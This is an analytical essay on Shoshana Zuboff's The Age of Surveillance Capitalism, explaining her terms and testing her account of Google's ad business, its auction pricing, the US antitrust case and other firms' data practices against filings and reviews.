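# Shoshana Zuboff's The Age of Surveillance Capitalism: behavioral surplus and prediction products

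## The argument of the book and the terms it uses

Surveillance capitalism is a name for an economic order in which companies treat human experience as free raw material, turn it into data, and make money by predicting and then shaping what people do. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made the name widely known with her international bestseller *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She traces the order to Google, which in her account learned around 2001 to use leftover records of people's searches to predict which ads they would click. Critics have disputed how new this form of business is and how well the predictions work.

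Zuboff joined Harvard Business School in 1981 and became one of its first tenured women, according to *Shoshana Zuboff*, a biography from EPIC, the privacy group whose board she now chairs. Her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), grew out of research in computerized workplaces, including a paper mill in the American South that she visited repeatedly over six years. In it, she introduced the word "informating" for a side effect of automation, which is that a machine can also record the task it carries out. A supermarket scanner, for example, speeds up checkout and also gives managers data for stock control and market analysis. Such records can help workers understand their own work better or help managers watch them more closely. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* takes up the same problem outside the workplace.

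Zuboff began research for the book in 2006 with interviews at technology companies in the United States and Britain, and at first thought the practices she found there were management lapses. A house fire destroyed her notes. By the time she resumed in 2011, she had decided that she was looking at a new form of capitalism. A series of articles in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* began in 2013, as Lucas recounts in *The Surveillance Business*, and Zuboff published the academic paper "Big Other" in 2015. The German edition of the book appeared in October 2018 and the English one in January 2019. Sources disagree on whether she coined the term "surveillance capitalism". The Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019) credits her with coining it in 2014, while *Book review*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says she popularized it but did not invent it.

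### From a sore knee to a sale

The book opens with a definition in eight statements. The first, which Patrikarakos quotes in the *Literary Review*, describes "a new economic order that claims human experience as free raw material". The second calls that order parasitic, so the definition is partly an accusation. The order works through a sequence of steps, which an invented example can illustrate.

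Suppose a woman worried about a sore knee types "nee pain going down stairs" into a search engine on her phone. Her soreness and worry are experience in Zuboff's sense, because they belong to private life and nobody has yet bought or sold anything. *Rendition* is Zuboff's word for turning experience into behavioral data, and here it happens as the woman types. The search company now has the words of her query, along with what Zuboff calls collateral data. In the book's third chapter, *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Zuboff lists the number and pattern of search terms, the phrasing, spelling and punctuation, the time a person spends on a page, the clicks and the location.

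The company needs the words of the query to answer it, and perhaps the woman's location if she wants a clinic nearby. It can also use her misspelling, her correction and the page she settles on to improve results for the next person who types "nee pain". Zuboff calls this the *behavioral value reinvestment cycle* because the value that users create goes back to users as better search. She holds that Google used behavioral data for nothing else in its first years.

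The rest of the data is *behavioral surplus*. The company might store the late hour and the phone model, and link tonight's query to last month's searches for running shoes, but it needs none of this to explain why knees hurt on stairs. In *Caveat Usor*, a later book chapter, Zuboff argues that even data people give freely contain surplus, such as the exclamation marks in a post or the color saturation of a photograph.

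The same record may be surplus in one use and not in another. For example, one click on a physiotherapist's page can train the ranking of search results and also feed a model that chooses ads. An outsider who could see only the stored data would be unable to tell which of it was surplus. By Zuboff's test, a company that collects behavioral data with permission, and solely to improve its product, practices capitalism but not surveillance capitalism.

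The next term is *machine intelligence*, which Zuboff takes from Google and which covers machine learning, older kinds of algorithm and statistical prediction. She calls these systems the new "means of production" because they process behavioral data as a factory processes ore. In the example, the system compares the woman's records with those of millions of other people. It finds, say, that searchers with her pattern click on 4 percent of the ads they see for knee braces, against 1 percent for searchers in general. The share of people shown an ad who click on it is the *click-through rate*. An estimate that this woman has a 4 percent chance of clicking tonight is a *prediction product*. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), Zuboff's article in the journal *New Labor Forum*, defines such products as calculations of what individuals and groups will do "now,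 soon, and later".

The paying customer is a company that makes knee braces. It bids for space beside the search results, and the search company weighs the bid by the estimated chance of a click. If the woman clicks, the brace maker pays the search company. She pays nothing and is not a party to the sale. Zuboff calls this kind of market a *behavioral futures market* because its buyers are in effect betting on what people will do.

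The brace maker buys a place on a page. It doesn't receive the woman's records or the figure of 4 percent, but the prediction helps decide who gets the place and at what price. Zuboff notes that advertisers complained that Google's "quality score", which is partly based on predicted clicks, was a black box. So her "product" is in practice an input to what Google sells. This also explains how Google can truthfully deny selling personal data. Zuboff told The Intercept (2019) that she heard Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, make that denial in a speech early in 2012, and that she called data scientists she knew. In the book, she answers that the company keeps the raw material and sells what it makes from it.

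More data makes for better predictions, so competition pushes companies to collect ever more of it. Zuboff calls this the *extraction imperative*, and it rewards economies of scale. Once every competitor has a large volume of data, the *prediction imperative* takes over, and companies look for more kinds of data. Zuboff calls the gain from this variety *economies of scope*. Companies seek breadth by collecting data beyond the browser, in the car, the street and the kitchen, and depth by collecting data on voice, gait and mood. A phone's record of how the woman walks would reveal more about her knee than her spelling does. The last step is to influence behavior as well as forecast it, for instance by timing an offer to the moment she passes a pharmacy. Zuboff calls the resulting gain in certainty *economies of action*.

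A company that can do this at scale has what she calls *instrumentarian power*: the power to know and shape people's behavior for other people's ends, through a network of connected devices that she names Big Other. She distinguishes it sharply from totalitarianism, whose rulers used terror and wanted to possess their subjects' minds. Instrumentarian power, she writes in *Caveat Usor*, arrives "with a cappuccino, not a gun", and its owners do not care what anyone believes. Zuboff calls this stance radical indifference. The search company, for example, earns its fee from the click whether or not the brace helps the knee. She traces the stance to the behaviorism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted a science of observable behavior that made no reference to inner life. The sociologist Sébastien Broca, in his review *Surveil and Predict* (2019), objects that the ambition is old. Edward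 Bernays, a founder of public relations, was already writing in the 1920s about consumers who respond as if to the press of a button. Zuboff grants in the *New Labor Forum* article that advertisers have always tried to shape behavior. Her claim of novelty rests on automation, constant monitoring and greater effectiveness, the last of which has to be measured.

### Technology, users and advertising

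Zuboff insists that surveillance capitalism is an economic logic, though readers often take the book for an attack on algorithms or smartphones. She argues that this logic depends on such technologies, but that they do not require it. When the public learned in 2009 that Google kept search histories, Schmidt explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that the company, not the search engine, decides to keep the records, because it profits from them.

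Zuboff's best illustration compares the "Aware Home" with Google's Nest thermostat. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech planned the Aware Home as a house full of sensors in which all the information would stay on wearable computers under the occupants' control. The Nest also senses movement and learns a household's habits, but it uploads the data to Google's servers, under terms that allow sharing with third parties. Two University of London scholars whom Zuboff cites calculated that a buyer who connected it to other devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. The comparison shows that similar sensors can be used to benefit either occupants or a company, but not that the first design could have been commercially viable, since the Aware Home was a university project with no investors to satisfy.

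Zuboff objects to Google's business model rather than its size, so on her view breaking up the company could leave several smaller firms running the same business.

Zuboff describes users as the source of raw material for predictions, which are the product. A second misreading of the book is that users themselves are the product. HuffPost, for example, introduced an interview with her by summing up the book as "we are the marketable product", but she rejects the old saying that if a service is free, you are the product. She does not consider users customers either, because they pay no price, or workers, because they draw no wage and do not operate the means of production. She therefore rejects proposals to pay people for their data. Payment would legitimize the taking by putting a price on it, and she objects to companies turning people's lives into data in order to control them.

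Both parts of this claim can be disputed. Economists often describe a search engine as a two-sided market, a business that serves two groups and charges only one of them. On that description, the woman with the sore knee does take part in an exchange, giving her attention and getting an answer. Zuboff answers that the woman's dealings with Google lie outside the market until the company brings the data into it. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of an exchange. Broca's objection has more substance. He argues that by treating users purely as a source of material, Zuboff overlooks labor, including the work of employees and contractors and the unpaid work of users who fill social networks with content and help to train AI systems.

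Zuboff regards advertising as only the first use of the method. She expects prediction to spread to other industries, as mass production spread from cars. Any business with an interest in future behavior could be a buyer, and an insurer might pay to know which customers will need a new knee. The comparison is as much a forecast as a description, since by her own figures Google's targeted advertising still brought in 89 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2016. One of the cases she gave the Harvard Gazette also fits only part of the scheme. Breathing machines for people with sleep apnea were secretly sending usage data to health insurers, which could use it to justify lower payments. This is surveillance for profit outside advertising, but the insurers were checking what patients had already done, and nobody in this example sold a prediction. Broca finds the boundaries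 of surveillance capitalism unclear, since the book supports reading it as one branch of the digital economy, the whole of it, or capitalism as a whole. He infers from the repeated comparisons of Google with Ford that Zuboff favors the last reading, but he does not think she establishes it.

### The evidence behind the argument

Google did not give Zuboff inside access, so she works from public material produced by the companies and their people: patents, earnings calls, speeches, policies, articles by Google's chief economist Hal Varian, and a memoir by a former executive, Douglas Edwards. She contrasts Google's secrecy with the openness of General Motors, where the management writer Peter Drucker did the field studies for a famous 1946 book. She also draws on interviews she conducted between 2012 and 2015 with 52 data scientists from 19 companies. She describes her method as a mixture of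 social science and the essay.

The patents are the most solid part of the evidence. In 2003 three Google computer scientists filed one on generating user information for targeted advertising. They describe how to build a profile of a person from searches, pages viewed and other signals, including details the person has not supplied. Their example is an ad for prostate cancer screening shown only to profiles marked male and aged 45 or over. They also say that profiles are incomplete partly because users have privacy concerns, and they offer ways to fill the gaps. This is strong evidence of what Google's engineers wanted to do and knew how to attempt, but a patent cannot prove that the company built the system as described or that its guesses were right. Zuboff writes that the invention made it possible to know what a person "was thinking, feeling, and doing", and that "mathematical certainty"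 would replace guesswork, whereas the inventors use the more tentative words "inferred", "presumed" and "deduced".

Memoirs and executives' remarks are evidence of motive. Edwards recalls that Larry Page, Google's cofounder, opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and endanger the collection of data, and that Page said in 2001, "Your whole life will be searchable." This is direct testimony that Google's leaders saw the value of personal data early and preferred not to discuss it, though it comes from one man's recollection. Zuboff concedes that any firm has sound business reasons to hide the source of its profits. Earnings calls can show how much money came in and what executives told investors about its source, but not how much was due to surplus data rather than a better auction or a growing number of users.

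The interviews have a different weakness. Zuboff promised her informants anonymity and found many of them through colleagues, which is reasonable in a secretive industry but means other researchers can't check the answers or tell how typical they are. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that his company's digital prompts could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". She reports no comparison with customers who received no prompts, so the figure is his own estimate of how well his product works. Broca thinks the problem runs through the book. He writes that the digital economy depends on promises to investors, and that Zuboff tends to treat those promises as accurate descriptions. He cites her treatment of the MIT researcher Alex Pentland, one of whose companies boasted that it could "explain and predict any sort of human behavior". Zuboff criticizes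 the social consequences of that program at length, but accepts that it would work.

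## How Google turned leftover search data into revenue, 1998–2004

Google's logs recorded every search. According to Zuboff's *New Labor Forum* article, the company at first treated the logs as waste and did not store them safely or methodically. Its engineers then found that they could use the logs to teach the search engine which results people wanted. Zuboff calls this the behavioral value reinvestment cycle, and it left Google with no surplus to sell. In 2001, she writes, Google was still one of many startups with "eyeballs" but no revenue.

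When the dot-com crash came in 2000, Google's investors grew impatient. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had earlier said they disliked advertising. But according to Broca's summary of the book, Page did not want to end up like Nikola Tesla, who never profited from his inventions. Until then, advertisers had chosen the search terms beside which their ads appeared. Google now used its records of behavior to judge which ads suited which searches, which made each ad worth more to the advertiser. Zuboff calls the change a historic turning point because users became a means to profits made from other customers. The public learned how large those profits were when Google sold shares on the stock market in 2004. Zuboff writes that "on the strength of its secrets" the company had increased its revenue by 3,590 percent, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

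Readers can check this story against Google's own accounts in its *Form S-1* (2004), which the company filed with the U.S. securities regulator before its share sale.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Profit or loss ($ million) | Main change in the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 | −6.1 | Licenses its search engine to other websites |
| 2000 | 19.1 | −14.7 | Sells ads matched to search words and charges by the view |
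| 2001 | 86.4 | 7.0 | Makes its first profit |
| 2002 | 347.8 | 99.7 | Charges for clicks in its AdWords program; adds ads beside search results on partner sites |
| 2003 | 961.9 | 105.6 | Adds ads matched to the content of partners' pages |

Google was already profitable in 2001, when advertising brought in 77 percent of its revenue. It had been selling ads matched to search words since early 2000, before the date Zuboff gives for the turning point. Her account of financial pressure is more plausible. At the end of 2000 Google held $19.1 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover little more than another year of losses at that year's rate. In the founders' letter, Page described the investors as "patient and willing to stay with Google", but he was writing to sell shares and had good reason to present the company as harmonious.

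The growth figure of 3,590 percent needs adjusting because the 2004 revenue includes advertising on partner sites and the 2001 revenue does not. ClickZ's *Google Hits Record Revenue Levels*, published after the flotation, gives total revenue for 2004 as $3.2 billion. Google (2005) explained in its results that it counted revenue before deducting the money it passed on to partner sites. Comparing the S-1 with the later *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* suggests that partners received about 40 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2004. If that share held all year, Google kept about $1.9 billion, or 22 times its 2001 revenue rather than 37 times.

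### How to price a click

In 2002, Google began charging AdWords customers by the click instead of by the view, so an ad that nobody clicked earned it nothing, however high the bid. Google therefore needed to estimate how likely people were to click. This predicted click-through rate is the first prediction product in Zuboff's history.

Suppose two companies want the same ad slot beside Google's search results. Company A bids $2.00 a click, and Google predicts that 1 percent of people who see its ad will click. Company B bids $0.80, but its predicted rate is 4 percent. If Google ranks the ads by bid alone and charges the winner the next-highest bid, Company A wins and pays $0.80 a click. A thousand views produce ten clicks, and Google earns $8.

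Google can instead multiply each bid by the predicted rate, which gives the amount the bidder is offering per view:

- A offers $2.00 × 0.01 = $0.020 per view.
- B offers $0.80 × 0.04 = $0.032 per view.

B now wins and pays the lowest price per click that keeps it ahead of A, which is $0.020 ÷ 0.04 = $0.50. A thousand views produce forty clicks, so Google earns $20. B's customers also get an ad that more of them want to click.

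The gain depends on how accurate the forecast is. If only 1.5 percent of people clicked on B's ad, Google would earn $7.50 per thousand views, less than it would have made by ranking on bids alone. By 2004, Google was often running hundreds of millions of auctions a day, so small improvements in prediction were worth a lot of money.

In the filing, Google described a ranking that combined each advertiser's maximum bid with the ad's click-through rate and "other factors". An ad that people ignored moved down the page even if the advertiser bid a high price. Google also reduced each winner's price to the minimum needed to hold its position. In Google's example, three ads had equal click-through rates and bids of $1.00, $0.60 and $0.50, so the top bidder paid $0.61, one cent more than the next bid. Zuboff reports that Schmidt credited Varian's early work on these auctions with helping Google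 realize that "we were in the auction business".

The simplest way to forecast an ad's click rate is to average its past results, but a new ad has none and a rare search offers few. Machine learning helps by drawing on other ads and searches. For each past display, the system has features such as the search words, the ad's wording and its position on the page, along with a record of whether the person clicked. It gives each feature a weight, calculates the chance of a click, compares that figure with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can estimate a click rate for a combination of ad and search that has never occurred.

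Some features help predict ad clicks only in combination. The word "brace", for example, favors a medical ad when it appears with "knee" and an orthodontist's ad when it appears with "teeth". Zuboff quotes a technical paper on capturing such "predictive feature interactions" to improve click-through rates. She argues that thousands of contributions like it make up an expensive and exclusive means of production. The methods she quotes are more elaborate than anything Google described to investors in 2004.

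### What kind of market this is

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a set price on a later date, and either party can usually sell its side of the contract before then. Google's auction, by contrast, sold a place on a page at the moment of a search, and advertisers could generally end their agreements at any time. It resembled a futures market in that the price depended on a forecast of behavior. In the example, A lost its place because of a prediction about future clicks.

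Zuboff writes that prediction products advise customers "where and when to place their bets". Advertisers who paid by the view were betting on clicks. Under the newer system, Google earned nothing from the ad space unless somebody clicked, so it carried that risk itself, and the advertiser bet that a click would lead to a sale. In April 2004 Google began to forecast part of that too, with a feature that could lower the price of a click on partner sites if the click was expected to be worth less to the advertiser. "Behavioral futures market" is therefore a useful metaphor for how Google set prices, but it poorly describes what Google and its advertisers agreed to.

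Economists instead call Google a two-sided market. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, whom Zuboff cites, argue that how such a company divides its charges between the two groups it serves affects how much business it does. A newspaper can sell cheaply to readers because a large readership attracts advertisers. Google also compared itself to a newspaper in its filing, but to make a point about keeping ads separate from search results. It listed users, advertisers and partner websites as its three main constituencies.

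Zuboff replies in her article that Google takes its raw material from dealings outside the market. This does distinguish Google from the traditional newspaper, which sold its readers' attention but did not record which paragraphs each of them lingered over. It does not refute the economists, since a company can balance charges between two groups and also collect data from one of them. It is harder to settle whether people can be said to trade something they do not know they are giving up.

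### Search words or personal profiles

Google's annual revenue had already grown elevenfold in two years when Krishna Bharat, Stephen Lawrence and Mehran Sahami applied for a US patent on filling gaps in user profiles. They filed the application on December 31, 2003, according to the European Patent Office's *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2006). The application therefore does not show that Google grew rich by building profiles of individuals, although it could easily lead readers of the book to that conclusion.

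Four months later, Google told investors that it chose ads based on the search terms people entered or the content they were viewing. Advertisers could also select a region or language. Search results tailored to an individual's interests were still a prototype on an experimental page called Google Labs. Google attributed its growth mainly to more paid clicks and displayed ads rather than higher fees. It added that charging by the click had helped attract many more advertisers.

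Ads based on a person's history came later. In October 2005, a post on a privacy lawyer's blog, *Google files for behavioral targeting* (2005), described targeting by past searches and website visits as technology that Google "is working on". Google began testing "interest-based" ads on YouTube and partner sites only on March 11, 2009. In *Making ads more interesting* (2009), Google executive Susan Wojcicki wrote that the new system would link categories such as gardening or cars to a person's browser, based on the sites visited. Until then, she wrote, Google had chosen ads "based mainly on what your interests are at a specific moment". Google's notice to partner sites, *Driving monetization with ads that reach the right audience* (2009), also describes the earlier ads as targeted by page content or placement.

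The word "mainly" does not rule out some earlier use of personal history, and Google had an interest in appearing cautious. Still, these documents suggest that the early growth came from search words and click records. In 2003 the woman with the sore knee would probably have seen an ad for a brace because she had typed "knee pain" and earlier searchers had clicked on that ad. Her searches for running shoes the month before would have made little or no difference.

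The article itself describes the breakthrough as matching ads to keywords, which does not require user profiles. This weakens the impression left by Zuboff's patent example more than it weakens her theory. Records of ad clicks are behavioral data, and Google used them to earn money rather than to answer searches, so they count as surplus under her definition. However, an ad's click-through rate describes users as a group rather than individually.

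### Surplus and service data

The antitrust case *United States v. Google* provides better evidence on whether surplus can be separated from the data a service needs. On August 5, 2024, a federal court in Washington held that Google had used exclusive contracts with browser developers, device manufacturers and wireless carriers to unlawfully monopolize general search and the text ads that accompany it (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024).

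The case dealt in part with the value of click data. The court described "user-side data" as data that Google collects by pairing a query with the response to it, such as which link a person clicks, how long they hover over it, and how quickly they click back. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a passage that describes user data as "a critical input that directly improves [search] quality" at every stage of the search process.

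These signals closely resemble what Zuboff calls collateral data. The court's description supports her account of Google's early years, when clicks made search better. It also makes her definition of surplus harder to apply, because data counts as surplus only once the service has all it needs. If each extra click improves the results a little, a company can always argue that it has not reached that point.

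Sorting data by use is more practical. In the remedies opinion of September 2, 2025, the court required Google to share certain search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, but not ads data. The court was trying to restore competition, so it did not have to decide how much data a search engine needs. It still distinguished data used for search from data used for advertising, although a click that helps both would be hard to classify. The remedy would not satisfy Zuboff, since it gives more companies access to behavioral data.

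The outcome of the Google search monopoly case remains open because both sides have appealed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 5, 2025) dealt with the wording of the final judgment. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google had asked the court to overturn the verdict. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They have also been arguing in the trial court over how far the remedies extend (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust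 Fixes*).

In 2024, the court also found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices" for search text ads, meaning prices above those a competitive market would allow (quoted in Israel's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides from the case). Some of Google's later income therefore came from a lack of competition, which limits what its revenue can prove about its predictions. Lack of competition is a weaker explanation for the growth before 2004, which came mostly from more clicks and ads rather than higher fees.

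### How much Google concealed

Zuboff's best evidence of Google's secrecy comes from Edwards, the former executive. In passages she quotes in her 2019 article, he describes Page and Brin as "hawks" on capturing and keeping data. Page questioned the wisdom of a reception-lobby screen showing a continuous stream of search queries. He also "tried to kill" Google Zeitgeist, an annual summary of trends in search terms. Either the screen or the summary could have reminded outsiders how much Google knew about what people were looking for.

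Edwards writes that Page wanted to avoid both trouble over privacy and anything that would "reveal our technological secrets". A company worried about Microsoft and Yahoo would have had reason to be similarly secretive. Google did not volunteer its revenue figures as soon as it had something to show. In the founders' letter, Page acknowledged that Google had kept business information "closely held" and said this had helped it against competitors. He also wrote that a legal deadline for large private companies to report like public ones had hastened the decision to sell shares.

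Zuboff goes further than Edwards's memoir, writing that secrecy protected "operations designed to be undetectable" and methods intended to override users' awareness. The passages from Edwards are serious evidence that the founders wanted to avoid public attention to data collection, but they do not show engineers designing a system so that users could not detect it.

Google also disclosed some of its methods. It told investors in its April 2004 share prospectus that clicks affected the ranking of ads. Its patent applications on profiles and past searches became public in 2005, and the privacy lawyer's blog discussed one of them that October. But few people using a search engine would have read these documents.

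## The spread to Facebook, Microsoft and daily life, 2004–2018

When Google went public in 2004, other companies could see how much money its advertising method could make. In Zuboff's history, Facebook was the first big company to follow, and Microsoft did the same after 2014. Telephone and cable companies came next, followed by other firms with no roots in Silicon Valley. She has good evidence that all of them collected more data, but it is less clear how much they earned from it. Most of them made their money mainly in other ways.

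### Facebook

Zuboff writes in *Caveat Usor* that surveillance capitalism "migrated to Facebook" with Sheryl Sandberg, a Google advertising executive who became Facebook's chief operating officer in 2008. Sandberg knew how to run an advertising business at great scale, but Facebook had begun moving toward surveillance capitalism before she arrived. In November 2007 it launched a new ad system and Beacon, a feature that told people's friends what they had bought on other websites.

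The Like button, which Facebook offered to other websites in April 2010, let the company record visits to pages outside Facebook. When a shop or newspaper puts the button on a page, the visitor's browser fetches it from Facebook's servers. The request can carry the page's address and a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser, so Facebook can log the visit even if the visitor doesn't click the button. In November 2010 a Dutch doctoral researcher, Arnold Roosendaal, showed that the button also tracked people who had never joined Facebook. Zuboff writes that by May 2011 a third of the world's 1,000 most visited websites carried it. Facebook's chief technology officer said the company did not use the buttons for tracking. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would use them to build profiles for advertising.

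Zuboff reads these events as a "dispossession cycle" with four stages. A company takes data without asking, waits for people to get used to it, makes limited concessions when regulators object, and then pursues the same data by another route. Facebook's concession was a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had accused it of deceiving users about privacy. The dates fit the cycle well, but they do not prove that Facebook planned it. Roosendaal showed that Facebook was receiving the data in 2010, and the company may have decided only later to use it for ads. Zuboff says Google began this way, by finding a use for records it already had.

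Of all the companies that followed Google, Facebook fits Zuboff's scheme best, because nearly all its revenue came from advertisers ($9.2 billion of $9.3 billion in the second quarter of 2017). The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018), which drew on a confidential document, reports that Facebook offered a service called "loyalty prediction". The service could identify millions of people "at risk" of leaving one brand for another, so that a brand could aim ads at them before they left. The data Facebook mentioned included location, device details, Wi-Fi networks, video viewing and friendships. One of its methods was gradient boosted decision trees, which build a long series of simple yes-or-no sorting rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

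Facebook told The Intercept that describing FBLearner Flow, its internal machine learning system, as a marketing tool was a "mischaracterization", but said it had been open about using machine learning for ads. MIT Technology Review quoted a spokesperson as saying that many other ad platforms did the same. Zuboff cites the system's output of more than 6 million predictions a second to convey the scale of Facebook's prediction operation. The figure comes from a public 2016 engineering post about the system, which had many uses, and she does not say how many of the predictions served advertisers. The Intercept did not report how often the loyalty forecasts were right.

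Loyalty prediction also fits awkwardly with Zuboff's claim that these companies sell certainty. A brand that pays to learn which customers are about to leave hopes to keep them, which would make the prediction wrong. The law professor Frank Pasquale had the opposite worry, telling The Intercept that once Facebook has made a prediction, it has "a financial interest in making it true".

### Microsoft, Verizon and Amazon

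Microsoft came late to search advertising. Satya Nadella, who ran its search business before he became chief executive in 2014, said in 2009 that search was "a game of scale" and that Microsoft had too little scale to make its ads relevant. Its search engine, Bing, collects searches and clicks and sells ads, as Google's does. In 2015 Microsoft gained more sources of data. People asked its digital assistant, Cortana, more than a billion questions in the three months after launch, and searches from the Windows 10 task bar went to Bing.

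Microsoft encouraged Windows 10 users to choose an "express install" that switched on every data-sharing setting. Testers at the website Ars Technica turned those settings off and disabled Cortana, and found that the system still sent information to Microsoft. Some of this information may not be surplus by Zuboff's own test, since software makers also use such reports to find faults. In 2016 Microsoft paid $26.2 billion for LinkedIn, a network where 450 million people listed their jobs and professional contacts. Nadella told investors that the purchase could improve ad targeting and bring in subscriptions.

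Zuboff writes that the stock market "richly rewarded" this turn toward surveillance revenue, as Microsoft's value rose from about $315 billion in early 2014 to more than $500 billion in January 2017. Search ads can explain little of that rise. Bing made its first profit in 2015, with about $1 billion of ad revenue in a quarter when Microsoft as a whole took in about $20 billion, mostly from software, cloud services and devices. LinkedIn also earned more from recruiters than from advertisers. Investors were more likely responding to growth in cloud computing.

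Verizon, the largest US telecom company, could watch its customers' web traffic directly. In 2012 it quietly began adding a tracking number to the requests that their phones sent to unencrypted websites. Deleting cookies or browsing in private mode didn't stop the tracking. Verizon and its partners used the number to judge which ads would suit each customer, and advertisers paid for this targeting. Because these customers were already paying a monthly bill, the example is good support for Zuboff's argument against the common view that people are tracked in exchange for free services.

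The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, reached a $1.35 million settlement with Verizon in 2016 that required the company to get customers' consent for the tracking number. By then Verizon had bought the internet company AOL for its advertising technology, and in 2017 it added Yahoo's core business. It combined the two in a subsidiary called Oath, which had 1.3 billion monthly users. But access to so much behavioral data did not guarantee a profitable advertising business. Verizon still earned most of its money from subscriptions, and in December 2018 it wrote off about $4.6 billion of Oath's value.

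Zuboff's account of Amazon rests more on expectation. The company's Alexa assistant takes spoken requests at home, and in her *New Labor Forum* article Zuboff says that Amazon learns to turn people's living habits into predictions for sale to services such as plumbers, cleaners and restaurants. She cites Amazon's agreement to put its speakers in nearly 5,000 Las Vegas hotel rooms, and a patent for an algorithm that would listen for words such as "love" or "bought" and respond with offers. The hotel deal shows how widely Amazon wanted to spread the device, and the patent describes a possible use for it, but neither is evidence that such services were buying predictions. Amazon took most of its revenue from retail and much of its profit from cloud computing. If it used Alexa's data to sell more of its own goods, it was using the predictions itself rather than selling them to other businesses.

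### From scale to scope to action

Zuboff attributes this expansion to competition, beginning with the extraction imperative, the pressure to collect ever more data. Nadella's complaint about Bing is good evidence of this pressure, because he was explaining a commercial weakness in his own business. Tim Armstrong, the former Google sales executive who ran Oath, also said that "scale is imperative." Competitors also changed what counted as acceptable practice for one another. In 2016, two years after Facebook's announcement about the Like button, Google said it might combine browsing records from its DoubleClick ad network with personal information from Gmail and other services.

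The prediction imperative then pushed companies to seek economies of scope by collecting more varied data. Google's Street View cars, which began photographing streets in 2007, also collected personal information from unprotected home Wi-Fi networks until the practice became public in 2010. In 2018 the head of Ford, Jim Hackett, talked of combining data from 100 million people in Ford vehicles with data the company's lending business already had on customers' incomes, jobs and marriages.

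Companies also sought more intimate data. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a Facebook document for advertisers about 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to Zuboff, Facebook's executives said the company could tell from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied targeting people based on their moods, and a former product manager, Antonio García Martínez, accused it of lying. The document does not establish how accurate Facebook's readings of mood were.

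Lending is a firmer test of whether unusual data can predict behavior. Some lenders in poor countries judge applicants using phone data, such as how often they charge the battery, whether they return calls, and how far they travel. Two economists Zuboff cites found that a model built on such behavior predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores. Such a model could help people with no credit history, but it requires a stranger to inspect much of their daily lives.

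Economies of action come last. Zuboff's examples include showing a runner a "buy" button when they are most elated, and shutting down a car when the owner is late with an insurance payment. Two of her cases show what a market for such interventions might look like outside advertising.

In the phone game Pokémon Go (2016), players walk to real places to catch imaginary creatures. Its maker, Niantic, began inside Google. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid to become locations in the game, and Zuboff compares paying for this "footfall" to paying for clicks on an advertisement. Niantic used the location of players' phones to run the game, and could see who arrived. It was clearly selling influence over where people go, though most of the game's income came from players buying virtual items. The game is a weaker example of a futures market, because a restaurant that pays for visitors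 does not need a forecast if the game can bring them in.

Car insurance is closer to a bet on the future, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a driver's risk. In what Zuboff calls behavioral underwriting, a device or app records how a customer drives, and the insurer uses the data to predict claims and set the premium. Mikkel Flyverbom's review *Digital powers* highlights her point that insurers can now raise the price immediately when a driver takes risks or doesn't wear a seatbelt. Insurers have always priced risk, but the constant measurement and the pressure on drivers to change their behavior are new. A careful driver may welcome both. Flyverbom complains more generally that the book leaves out how willingly people use digital services.

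### How intervention improves a forecast

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, worked out how prediction error changes when a platform can also change the behavior it predicts. As an invented example, suppose each person in a group has a 0.6 chance of buying a knee brace, and the platform forecasts 0.6. If a purchase counts as 1 and no purchase as 0, the expected error is the average squared gap between the outcome and the forecast, so a lower figure means a better forecast.

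- With no intervention, the error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- If nudges raise the chance of buying to 0.9 and the forecast stays at 0.6, the error is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18.
- If the platform also raises its forecast to 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The platform has made people more alike. When nearly everyone does the same thing, their behavior is easy to predict, even though the platform has gained no new information about anyone.

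Shmueli and Tafti's general formula separates the sources of error:

expected error = noise + (effect of the intervention + bias)² + variance

Noise is the variation that remains among people whose data in the model is identical. Bias is the true average minus the model's average forecast, and variance is the instability that comes from training on limited data. The formula was derived for continuous quantities, such as how often a driver uses an app, but the same arithmetic works here. In the second case above, the noise is 0.09 and the intervention adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.18.

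The middle term lets a platform hide a bad model. If the model had forecast a 0.9 chance of buying for people whose real chance was 0.6, its error would have been 0.33. Nudging those people until their real chance was 0.9 would remove the bias and cut the error to 0.09. A customer who saw only the results would think the forecast was good, but would be disappointed when using it on people nobody had nudged.

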